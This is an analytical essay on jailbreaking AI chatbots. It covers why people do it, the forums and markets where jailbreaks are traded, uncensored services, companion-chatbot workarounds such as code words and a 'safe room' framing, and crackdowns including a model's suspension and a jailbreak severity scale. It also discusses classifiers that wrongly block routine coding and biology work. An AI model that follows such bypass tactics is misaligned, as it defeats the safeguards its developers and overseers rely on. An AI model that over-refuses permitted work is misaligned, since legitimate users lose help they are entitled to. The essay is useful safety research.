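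However, the same updates made ChatGPT more capable, and people may have written longer prompts because it could now follow them. Websites also became the main source of prompts in September, which could have changed the average length even if nobody wrote differently. Creo and colleagues found no similar trend in WildChat, where the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month. WildChat records what people typed to a chatbot, whereas Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people thought worth sharing.

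Updates can also increase the number of jailbreaks without attracting new jailbreakers. After OpenAI's update of November 6, 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. But rewording a tenth of the text in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Users could repair their old prompts this way, and each repaired version might be added to a collection as a new jailbreak. A burst of posts after an update may therefore come from users repairing old prompts rather than protesting the restrictions.

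The study can't separate these effects from growth in the number of users, because it has no figures for how many people received refusals each month.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to label the topics of 137,154 posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% of the total in March 2023 to 0.4% in November 2025. Complaints about censorship or content policy fell only slightly, from 5.9% in January 2023 to 5.4% in November 2025.

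Growth alone would not have changed the percentage of posts about jailbreaks if new users had been as likely as earlier ones to write them. The forum would have needed roughly nine times as many posts overall to keep even the number of jailbreak posts level. Complaints about the rules stayed steady on this forum while jailbreak posts declined, so the decline is hard to explain by people becoming happier with the restrictions.

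But jailbreakers may have moved elsewhere. r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew seventeenfold between 2023 and its closure at the end of 2025, and Dai and colleagues think that discussion of other specialized uses may also have moved to dedicated forums. They excluded deleted and removed posts, so stricter moderation could also explain some of the fall. Their general explanation is that people post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Making ChatGPT swear was no longer new by 2025, which fits the idea that much early jailbreaking came from curiosity about a novelty.

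### The trade in jailbreaks and uncensored models

More recent research has focused on where people sell jailbreaks. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a report by Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across social platforms. According to the report, people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, while links on X lead newcomers to the other platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the report, told IT Brew that a niche interest had become "a cross-platform ecosystem that has its own division of labor".

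The important addition since 2023 is the shop at the final stage, but the people at each stage may have different motives. Someone on Discord might work on a jailbreak for fun and never learn that a stranger is selling it on Telegram. Aliapoulios also called his view of X's role "more a subjective interpretation than a data one", and Open Measures focuses especially on fringe platforms, where criminals probably outnumber hobbyists.

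People can sell jailbreaks without having a grievance against AI companies. Their customers are people who can't get an answer from an ordinary chatbot, so safeguards create the market, but only in the trivial sense that there would be nothing to jailbreak without them. Sellers also have a reason to keep a good method secret, whereas hobbyists who want credit have to show theirs to somebody. The security company Group-IB describes a vendor who offered subscriptions to reusable jailbreak templates for several mainstream models and released new versions within weeks of the old ones being flagged. This persistence doesn't necessarily show a grievance, because a subscription business has to keep its product working whatever its owner thinks of AI companies.

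Other security firms report plenty of activity without showing how much of it is jailbreaking. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* covers more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels, but these also include advertisements for tools that automate attacks. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* says a Russian-language user announced Fable 5's release on a dark-web forum the day after it came out. Bitsight, which studied forums and marketplaces from July 2025 to July 2026, says that much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work, and that users later moved from copying single prompts to repeatable, partly automated routines. These companies sell protection against the activity they describe. Forum sellers also have good reason to exaggerate what they offer, so the number of advertisements is a poor measure of how many jailbreaks work or how many people use them.

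Some sellers have stopped relying on jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that the security company Sophos found advertised on the hacking forum Exploit in August 2026. The advertisement offered answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" for $35 to $75 a month, although the service's website listed lower prices.

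Sophos asked the cheapest version of the service for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it supplied source code. The researchers didn't run the code, so they didn't confirm that it worked. The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was based on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

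A jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude can stop working whenever the company patches it. A service with no safeguards doesn't have that problem, and Sophos considers it the more stable option for criminals. Better patching may therefore have led some sellers to switch from jailbreaks to these services. The switch would look like a success for the safeguards in a study that counted only jailbreaks, but like a backfire in one that counted illicit AI services. It is closer to displacement, and nobody has measured whether criminals now get more or less help from AI in total.

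The far right also has an outside motive for jailbreaking, because it has political uses for the output. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, examines jailbreaking by this group. A politer refusal would not remove the far right's reasons, or the sellers' reasons, to look for a way around it.

### Companion-chatbot users

Users of companion chatbots, which play a friend, a lover or a fictional character, also share ways to get around filters. Most seem to want a particular story or relationship and would be glad if the filter were removed.

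Character.AI lets users design characters and chat with them. Over several years it has restricted sexual content, presumably because so many of its users were minors. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,078 Reddit posts from forums for Character.AI users. Some users complained that characters turned every conversation sexual, but complaints of too little sexual content were far more common. The filter could cut off a reply halfway through or stop a story just before its climax, and users also blamed it for making characters duller.

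Some users asked one another for help with "jailbreaking". Others reported what they had tried, and those who showed off a success received praise, such as "Wow that is amazing, how did you get it past the filter?" The praise suggests that beating the filter brought some status. But the commenter also asked for the method, and people who want a method can praise a success without caring about beating the filter for its own sake. Kieserman and colleagues don't say how many posts discussed workarounds.

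Earlier research suggests that the two motives can mix. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard et al., 2025) cites work showing that users of these forums treat conversations that go wrong or break taboos as entertainment, which encourages members to test limits. In the paper's own data, activity surged on newer companion forums such as r/CharacterAI in late 2022, while the established r/Replika stayed steady. Forum growth can evidently follow the arrival of a popular product, even where users constantly argue about filters.

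Users often suggest moving to another service when filters tighten. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) studied 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people disclosed romantic or sexual relationships with chatbots. About a quarter of the posts concerned the companies' rules, including filters and moderation, and these topics became more prominent over time. Users often asked for or recommended alternatives with looser moderation. Several said they had left one company's product, but they kept using AI companions.

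This looks more like people looking for another service than rebelling against restrictions. However, 91% of the posters appear only once in the data, so Chang and colleagues can't show whether someone who recommended another service moved there, or came back a month later. Nearly 94% of the posts came from five forums, all about Replika or Character.AI, whose users may be less attached to a particular model than people who spend months with one ChatGPT persona.

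Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied the second group in *Large Language Lovers*. They collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum with more than 75,000 members who mostly use ChatGPT. In late 2025 they also surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. About a third of the forum's discussions were about changes to the model and ways of coping with them. Participants reworded their messages, used code words and gave the chatbot standing instructions meant to prevent refusals. Some copied their companion's memories to Claude, Grok or another company's chatbot, and one moved a companion to a model that could run on a personal computer.

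One participant ruled out jailbreaks because using one would be "like trying to hack it". The participant had set up an imaginary safe room where their AI companion could supposedly talk freely, and had later moved the companion to Grok. The safe room was a jailbreak by a broad definition, but the participant rejected the word and the attitude that went with it. Searching forums for "jailbreak" would miss many people like them.

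The survey respondents reported using such tactics more after a harmful model update, and also after joining a community that shared knowledge. This is some of the most direct evidence that a restriction and a forum can each increase attempts to get around a safeguard. But it relies on the recollections of 43 people, and those already determined to save their companion may have been more likely to look for a forum.

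Lee and colleagues conclude that restricting companionship may not be the best intervention because participants were so determined to continue. But they recruited most participants through active companion communities, where they were unlikely to find people who had hit a guardrail and lost interest. The study shows how far committed users will go, but it doesn't measure how common such users are.

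These users had lost something they valued, so reactance theory would predict anger, and many were angry. But taking the companion to Grok fits attachment better, because it does nothing to defeat OpenAI's safeguards and might help a great deal if the user wants the companion back. Users could also protest. *Me and My Bot* (2026) reports that Replika restored erotic features after its users objected to losing them, so people who wanted those features could get them back without jailbreaking.

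The same study found that sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with AI companions. Companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many. Forum rules and embarrassment may reduce the number of sexual posts, so the figures don't measure how people use the chatbots in private. But they suggest that "demand for blocked content" is too narrow a description of what these users want. Some of them want back a familiar personality that the safeguard blocks, and getting a single forbidden answer would not replace it.

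### Open-weight models as a way out

People who want restricted content and don't care about the challenge of jailbreaking can instead run an open-weight model from which someone has removed the refusals. Blue41, a security project at the Belgian university KU Leuven, points out that the filters companies place around their own chatbots have no effect on such a model. Users also don't risk losing an account or having a company patch their method.

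Open-weight models are easier to jailbreak than closed ones, even with their refusals intact. In a talk summarized in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute reported that they were about 15 times easier to compromise. The institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, but the time needed to break some of them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. As the best closed models get harder to break, people who can get a good enough answer elsewhere have more reason to leave them.

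Open-weight models have a large audience. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run and adapt them. By April 2025, it was among the largest 1% of Reddit forums. The forum's size doesn't measure how many people want a model without refusals, because its members range from casual users to industry professionals, and many people run their own models for privacy or to avoid paying for each request.

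If reliable figures showed millions of people using such altered models, that would be evidence against the idea that users mainly enjoy beating a safeguard, because these models have no safeguard to beat. It would be weaker evidence against resentment, because somebody who dislikes being told no might download an uncensored model on principle. The engineer who was furious about an AI coding assistant's refusals recommended doing so. Under reactance theory, people can also restore a lost freedom by turning to something similar. High download numbers would thus fit both demand and anger, although the anger would be leading people away from jailbreaking forums.

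The early history shows why availability alone is a weak test. From April 2023, anyone could download Dolly, which answered most forbidden questions without a jailbreak, yet 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5. People may have enjoyed the challenge, but GPT-3.5 was also far larger and required no software setup, so they may have decided that a good answer was worth the trouble of a jailbreak.

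Luciferus suggests that convenience still matters. If Sophos is right that Luciferus is built on Qwen, its customers pay a monthly fee for a service based on a model they could download for free. They are apparently paying someone else to handle the technical work, as one would expect of people who just want the output.

A fairer test would track the same contributors to a jailbreaking forum before and after the release of an unrestricted model that is as good and as easy to use as the restricted one. People who wanted blocked content should post less after the release, while those who enjoy the challenge of getting past restrictions should keep posting.

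## Crackdowns on AI jailbreaking in 2025 and 2026

A crackdown gives researchers another chance to follow the same jailbreakers before and after a sudden change. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Reddit closed a large jailbreaking forum, X banned jailbreaking in its terms of service, Anthropic closed millions of accounts for various reasons, and the US government forced a model offline. Nobody seems to have tracked the people these measures affected. Most of the evidence comes from news reports, company figures and the behavior of one famous jailbreaker.

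### Reddit closes r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025 with a notice that the forum had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of Reddit. The notice didn't explain how the forum had interfered. PiunikaWeb cites a user who said the community had received no warning, and mentions speculation that its prompts might have disrupted Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI.

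Reactance theory predicts an angry response, because members lost something they had used for years, without notice and under a rule that didn't obviously apply. At least one blog post was angry. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* calls the closure a "power move" and argues that treating curiosity as hostility will teach users to see the platform as an adversary. That argument resembles deviancy amplification theory. The post also asserts that jailbreaking moved elsewhere, but it gives no figures for either claim.

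PiunikaWeb reported within hours that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms. It gave no numbers, and nobody seems to have published the size of any successor community. Jailbreakers had already been using Discord for years. Shen and colleagues collected prompts from six servers in 2023, and Pliny's server, which VentureBeat identifies as BASI PROMPT1NG, opened that May. A busy server in January 2026 is therefore not evidence of displacement without a comparison to its activity in November 2025.

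Even a known membership count would be hard to interpret. When r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, 183 accounts had posted the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found there. If that proportion held, about 3,100 of the 229,000 members at the end had posted one. A new Discord server with 3,100 members could contain all of those contributors, which would mean the community had survived almost intact, or a random 1% of the subreddit's members, which would mean it had nearly disappeared.

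Dai and colleagues found a decline in jailbreak posts on the general forum r/ChatGPT, but their data end in November 2025, before the closure. Any further fall there in 2026 might only have continued that trend. Extending the analysis by a few months would show whether members of the closed forum took their posts to r/ChatGPT, unless moderators there removed them first.

Other things were changing at the same time. PiunikaWeb says that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was also removing repositories, so jailbreakers may have lost more than one outlet. RoboRhythms complains that AI companies had promised adult modes but not delivered them. If a company delivered one in the following months, people who wanted erotica would have less reason to jailbreak its chatbot, and a researcher who looked only at the dates might attribute the resulting drop in jailbreaking to Reddit.

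### X bans jailbreaking in its terms

X's new terms of service took effect on January 15, 2026. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that they list attempts to bypass the platform's controls through "jailbreaking" or "prompt engineering, or injection" as a misuse. The 2024 terms had no such wording. PiunikaWeb reports that users who break the rule could lose their accounts, and that Pliny noticed the change and publicized it before it took effect.

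The clause seems to be aimed at people who attack Grok, the chatbot built into X, since it concerns X's own controls. It is less clear whether the clause also covers someone who posts a jailbreak for ChatGPT or Claude. This matters because the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed gathered on X when it was still Twitter, and Pliny announces new jailbreaks there.

There seem to be no published figures on how many accounts X has closed under the clause. Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks on X in June 2026, five months after the terms changed. Either the clause doesn't cover such posts or X chose not to apply it to the most conspicuous person it could have punished. The new terms are therefore a poor test of how jailbreakers respond to a crackdown, because there is no sign that X has used them much against jailbreakers.

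On the day the terms took effect, X also announced a restriction that users were far more likely to notice. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that X promised Grok would stop producing images of real people in a state of undress where such images are illegal. California's attorney general had called the "avalanche" of these images shocking. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* adds that the British regulator Ofcom had acted three days earlier, and that Grok had offered a "spicy" mode without the usual protections on adult content since July 2025. If attempts to jailbreak Grok rose after January 15, the image restriction would be a more likely cause than the clause in the terms, which few users read.

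The Grok affair also shows that users can want abusive images without being provoked by a safeguard, since they produced large numbers of them when there was little to stop them. Some of these users presumably looked for a way around the new limit. Their attempts would look like a reaction to the restriction to anyone who started counting on January 15, although the users had wanted the images before then.

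### Account bans

Anthropic publishes figures on account bans every six months. The table combines its reports for July to December 2025 and January to June 2026, with percentages calculated from its rounded totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
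| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but the figures don't show how many involved jailbreaking. Anthropic also closes accounts for other breaches of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service and for use in countries it doesn't support. One person can also open many accounts. The rise could reflect more users, more automated sign-ups or stricter enforcement. Ditton's work on control raises this problem for any count of offenders.

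Successful appeals are more relevant to the provocation argument because they identify people whose bans the company later reversed. People tend to react more strongly to restrictions they think are illegitimate, so if reactance drives jailbreaking, wrongful bans should provoke more of it than deserved ones. There were about 25 times as many successful appeals in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months.

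A user can reword a refused request within seconds, but a banned user also needs another account before trying again. Opening one with a competitor may be as easy as opening another with the same company. *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem* describes how chasepd, who works in security, lost access to every Anthropic service after what chasepd says was legitimate security work. Anthropic also blocked chasepd's phone number to prevent a new registration, and chasepd found other providers and came to prefer them. This is one person's report, and someone who returned under a false name would be less likely to blog about it.

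Warnings may affect people differently than bans do, since they leave the account open. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* explains that users typically get a warning when their prompts or the model's answers appear to conflict with the company's policies. OpenAI could use its records to compare users whose activity was just enough to trigger a warning with users whose activity fell just short. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the warning, so a difference in their later jailbreak attempts would show whether warnings deter people or provoke them.

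### The launch of Fable 5

Fable 5 is the best-documented case because Anthropic published its own account at several stages. The table gives the main dates. It also includes Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with conspicuous classifiers |
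| June 10 | Pliny claims to have jailbroken it, which Anthropic disputes |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts its controls on Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |
| July 24 | Pliny announces a decision to withhold a universal jailbreak |
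| August 7 | Anthropic loosens the biology classifiers |

According to Anthropic, government agencies, outside organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. This claim gave anyone who wanted to prove the company wrong a clear target. Anthropic also acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Under Laurin and colleagues' theory, that admission makes the restriction nonabsolute even for users who have never heard of a successful jailbreak.

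Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 and obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. The post included screenshots and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious dangers. The company described such coaxing as a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information.

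The two sides were partly arguing about different safeguards. Training a model to refuse is a safeguard, so overcoming its refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. But a model that no longer refuses is much less dangerous if a classifier still blocks the instructions for a weapon. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the restriction on cyberattacks as already broken. One of his readers doubted that this meant much, because the vast majority of users couldn't do what Pliny had done.

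Pliny regularly announces a jailbreak soon after a major release, so an attack on Fable 5 was to be expected even if Anthropic had publicized its classifiers less. The speed of the attack is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's confidence provoked it. The publicity might have drawn in other people who don't attack every new model. A study could test this by comparing the number of newcomers who posted jailbreaks for Fable 5 with the number for a less advertised model of similar ability.

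Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over its hidden limit on AI research. They had more technical skill than most users, but Anthropic gave way so quickly that there was little time to see whether they would try to break the limit.

### An order prompted by Amazon's researchers

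Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

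The order came two days after Pliny's post, but Anthropic says that the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with partners including Amazon.

The most serious official response to a jailbreak so far is weak evidence about organized amateurs, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass as professionals. Nothing suggests that a refusal had annoyed them or that they wanted status among jailbreakers. They could still have written their report even if Reddit, X and Discord had removed every jailbreaking community by then. A government may also take a well-known company's report more seriously than a screenshot on X.

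The finding seems to have been modest. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Willison (2026) cites the security expert Kate Moussouris, who argued that the controls harmed US cyber defense and who confirmed that the request behind them was ordinary. In a June 12 statement, Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all frontier model releases.

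Ordinary customers bore much of the disruption. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among customers in cybersecurity and technology. A commenter on Schneier's post asked why anyone would build a business on something that could disappear so suddenly, and recommended running AI on one's own machines. Customers who took that advice would be changing suppliers to avoid another suspension, and would not need to jailbreak anything.

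The order fits the theory of deviancy amplification poorly. In that theory, authorities single out rule-breakers and isolate them, but the government took the model away from everyone and punished no jailbreakers. The order did show that a report of a jailbreak could get a leading product taken off the market. That power might attract some people, especially those who dislike the company or AI in general. People who want to use the model have a reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks they discover.

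Fable 5 came back on July 1. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve it. A new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. But *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports that the classifier wrongly flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

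When the suspension ended, programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak faced more refusals, which could raise the number of jailbreak attempts even if nobody became more defiant. Anthropic hasn't said how many more requests the new classifier blocked, so nobody outside the company can estimate the increase.

### Grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4

In June, nobody had an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one, which was part of the trouble. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results.

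| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | The model matches experts or greatly speeds up their work |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works at the first or second try |
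| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | The method is already public |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and the assessment stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example because no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the finding that took Fable 5 offline would also score at or near the bottom, because many other models could reproduce it. This conclusion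 suits Anthropic, which published the draft after the government's order had forced it to suspend its newest models, but the comparison with other tools is reasonable.

Official grades could affect how jailbreakers compete for status. A CJS-4 would be an impressive achievement, and a published ranking might encourage people to try for one. Software pirates decided among themselves which cracks deserved respect, whereas this scale would let the jailbreakers' opponents decide which jailbreaks do.

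However, the scale grades jailbreaks by danger rather than by the difficulty that jailbreakers often admire. A method that takes great skill to use scores lower for ease of weaponization than one that anybody can copy. A brilliant jailbreak that unlocks only harmless information gets CJS-0. The scale doesn't cover system prompt extraction, which Pliny considers a personal strength, because Anthropic doesn't regard it as a cybersecurity risk. Jailbreakers who care about cleverness could reasonably ignore the grades, and a company could cite them to explain why it isn't worried about a widely shared screenshot.

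The discoverability criterion also gives people who don't want to make matters worse a reason to report jailbreaks privately, because a jailbreak's severity score rises once someone posts it on a forum. Hobbyists who earn credit by showing others their methods would have to give up some of that credit to keep the score down.

### Complaints from people with legitimate work

Anthropic's list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block shows why professionals complain about them. It divides requests into four categories. The first is prohibited uses, such as ransomware, all of which the classifiers are supposed to block. The second, high-risk dual use, includes breaking into a system with its owner's permission to test it. Anthropic accepts that this is everyday work for security professionals but blocks it until it can better identify who they are.

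Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, is mostly defensive. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as a safety margin. The last category is benign work, including debugging and fixing known flaws, where any block is likely a mistake.

The engineer who writes the blog techtipsy appears to have had two of these problems. In November 2026, a safeguard interrupted work on a simple security flaw in the engineer's own product, which looks like the benign work that Anthropic doesn't intend to block. The engineer also wanted to know whether published attack examples could be adapted for use against the company's services. That is closer to developing an exploit, which Anthropic blocks deliberately. Better classifiers could solve the first problem, but solving the second would require Anthropic to trust the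 user.

techtipsy says that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, then confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. The engineer had the technical knowledge to look for a jailbreak, but switching models got the work done. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) mentions other developers' reports of false alarms on ordinary configuration questions, without saying how common they were.

Biologists had even more to complain about at first, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. With advice from experts, they later rewrote the rules used to train the classifier and retrained it. The August 7 update let through many more questions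 about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which made it unsuitable for professional drug development.

The update created a chance to test the provocation argument, because Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% without announcing a similar change for cybersecurity. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 users a month were blocked on biology requests before the update and 200 of them tried to get around the block. After the update, 150 would be blocked, and 30 would try to get around it if the proportion stayed the same, or somewhat more if the users who are still blocked are more determined. If biology attempts fell well below 30 while attempts on the cybersecurity classifiers held steady, that would suggest the earlier, broader blocks had been provoking people.

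Anthropic should have the records to compare jailbreak attempts before and after August 7, since it keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It would need to identify attempts the same way in both periods and account for curious users who tested the new limits only because the company had announced them.

### Pliny withholds a jailbreak

On July 24, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but said that it would stay unpublished, partly for fear of "more model bans". If crackdowns reliably made jailbreakers more defiant, Pliny should have been among the first to respond by publishing. Pliny had told VentureBeat of an intense dislike of prohibitions, and Anthropic had publicly dismissed Pliny's previous claim about Fable 5.

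The government's order apparently deterred Pliny without threatening Pliny personally. Pliny wants people to have access to less restricted models, and a published jailbreak that led to another suspension would leave them with no access at all. That risk would not deter someone who only wanted to embarrass Anthropic, or a criminal, who would keep a working method secret anyway.

The statement is weaker evidence about how hard Pliny was trying than about how willing Pliny was to publish. Fable 5 had been available for fewer than four weeks in total by July 24, so if the claim is true, Pliny had kept working on it and made rapid progress despite the suspension and the new classifier. Pliny may have become both more determined to break the safeguards and more careful about the consequences.

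An unpublished jailbreak is also hard to verify. On June 30, Anthropic said that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Pliny could earn credit with admirers by announcing one without releasing it, while avoiding the kind of scrutiny that Anthropic had given the screenshots in June. Fear of bans was only part of the reason for withholding the method, so Pliny might have done so even if the government had never intervened.

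Secrecy makes the crackdown's effects harder to measure. If other jailbreakers followed Pliny's example, they would publish fewer jailbreaks, and fewer people could copy them. But Anthropic would also find it harder to fix weaknesses that jailbreakers kept to themselves. A researcher who counted posts would record a decline even if the number of working jailbreaks had grown.

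## Crackdowns on other online communities and their measured effects

Researchers have better evidence on similar crackdowns outside AI, against hate forums, drug markets and services that attack websites for money. In some cases they have years of weekly counts.

### Estimating what a crackdown caused

Suppose a forum with 1,000 posts a week closes, and its members then write 400 posts a week elsewhere. Those 400 posts are displacement, and the missing 600 are a reduction. If the members write 1,300 posts a week elsewhere, the closure may have backfired, or it may have reduced posting in a fast-growing community that might otherwise have reached 1,500. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the crackdown.

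One way to measure a crackdown's effect is to fit a trend to the weeks before it, adjust for seasonal variation, and compare the following weeks with what the trend predicts. This works badly if something else happens at the same time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a police operation in December 2022 against services that sell attacks on websites. In one of their four datasets, attacks after the operation were about 39% lower than their model predicted for those weeks without it. But attacks had also been about 37% lower around Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. Another dataset showed no dip at Christmas 2021, so the operation probably did have an effect, but with only the first dataset, a holiday dip could have been mistaken for that effect.

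A comparison group helps with this problem, because a holiday should affect both groups. Researchers measure the gap between the groups before and after the crackdown and attribute the change to the crackdown.

Researchers can also match usernames across the old site and the new one. This helps them tell whether individuals changed their behavior or the group changed because some members left. The method misses anyone who picks a new name.

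### Reddit's closures in 2015

In the summer of 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) examined what happened to everyone who had posted on either forum at least five times that year. They matched each member with a user of similar forums whose account was comparable in age, activity and rating.

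| | r/fatpeoplehate members | Their matches | r/CoonTown members | Their matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 22,211 | 22,211 | 3,347 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting on Reddit | 21% | 10% | 19% | 16% |
| Deleted their account | 12% | 11% | 21% | 13% |

Members who stayed on Reddit posted less after the closure, but their matches' posting fell by a similar amount. The members also used far fewer hateful words. Before the closure, r/CoonTown's members used about 40 more words from a list of hate terms in every 10,000 words than their matches did. Afterward they used about 8 more, and the gap shrank by 81%. For r/fatpeoplehate, the gap shrank by 91%.

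Part of that fall was inevitable because the earlier figures included posts on the two forums themselves, and the researchers had drawn up the list from words typical of those forums. A more informative finding is that hate speech did not increase significantly on the other Reddit forums where members became more active. Replacement forums such as r/fatpeoplehate2 appeared almost at once, but Reddit banned them or they died out within weeks.

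Word lists also go out of date if a group changes its slang. In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues trace a banned community's members by their distinctive vocabulary, whether or not the words are hateful. They describe earlier findings on such bans as mixed. A similar method might find displaced jailbreakers on general AI forums if they kept their old names for their techniques.

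Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured activity only on Reddit. Some members regrouped on Voat, a rival site with looser rules, where the researchers found 1,536 usernames identical to those of r/fatpeoplehate users. They conclude that the ban worked for Reddit but probably didn't make the internet as a whole less hateful.

### Communities that moved to their own websites

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it, excluding about two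 weeks on either side.

Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and by 73% among the incels. The number of people posting each day fell by 65% in the Trump community. Among the incels, the estimated fall in daily posters was larger than their earlier daily average. This is possible because r/Incels had been growing quickly until the ban, and the fall was measured against a projection in which that growth continued. Both communities also gained fewer newcomers.

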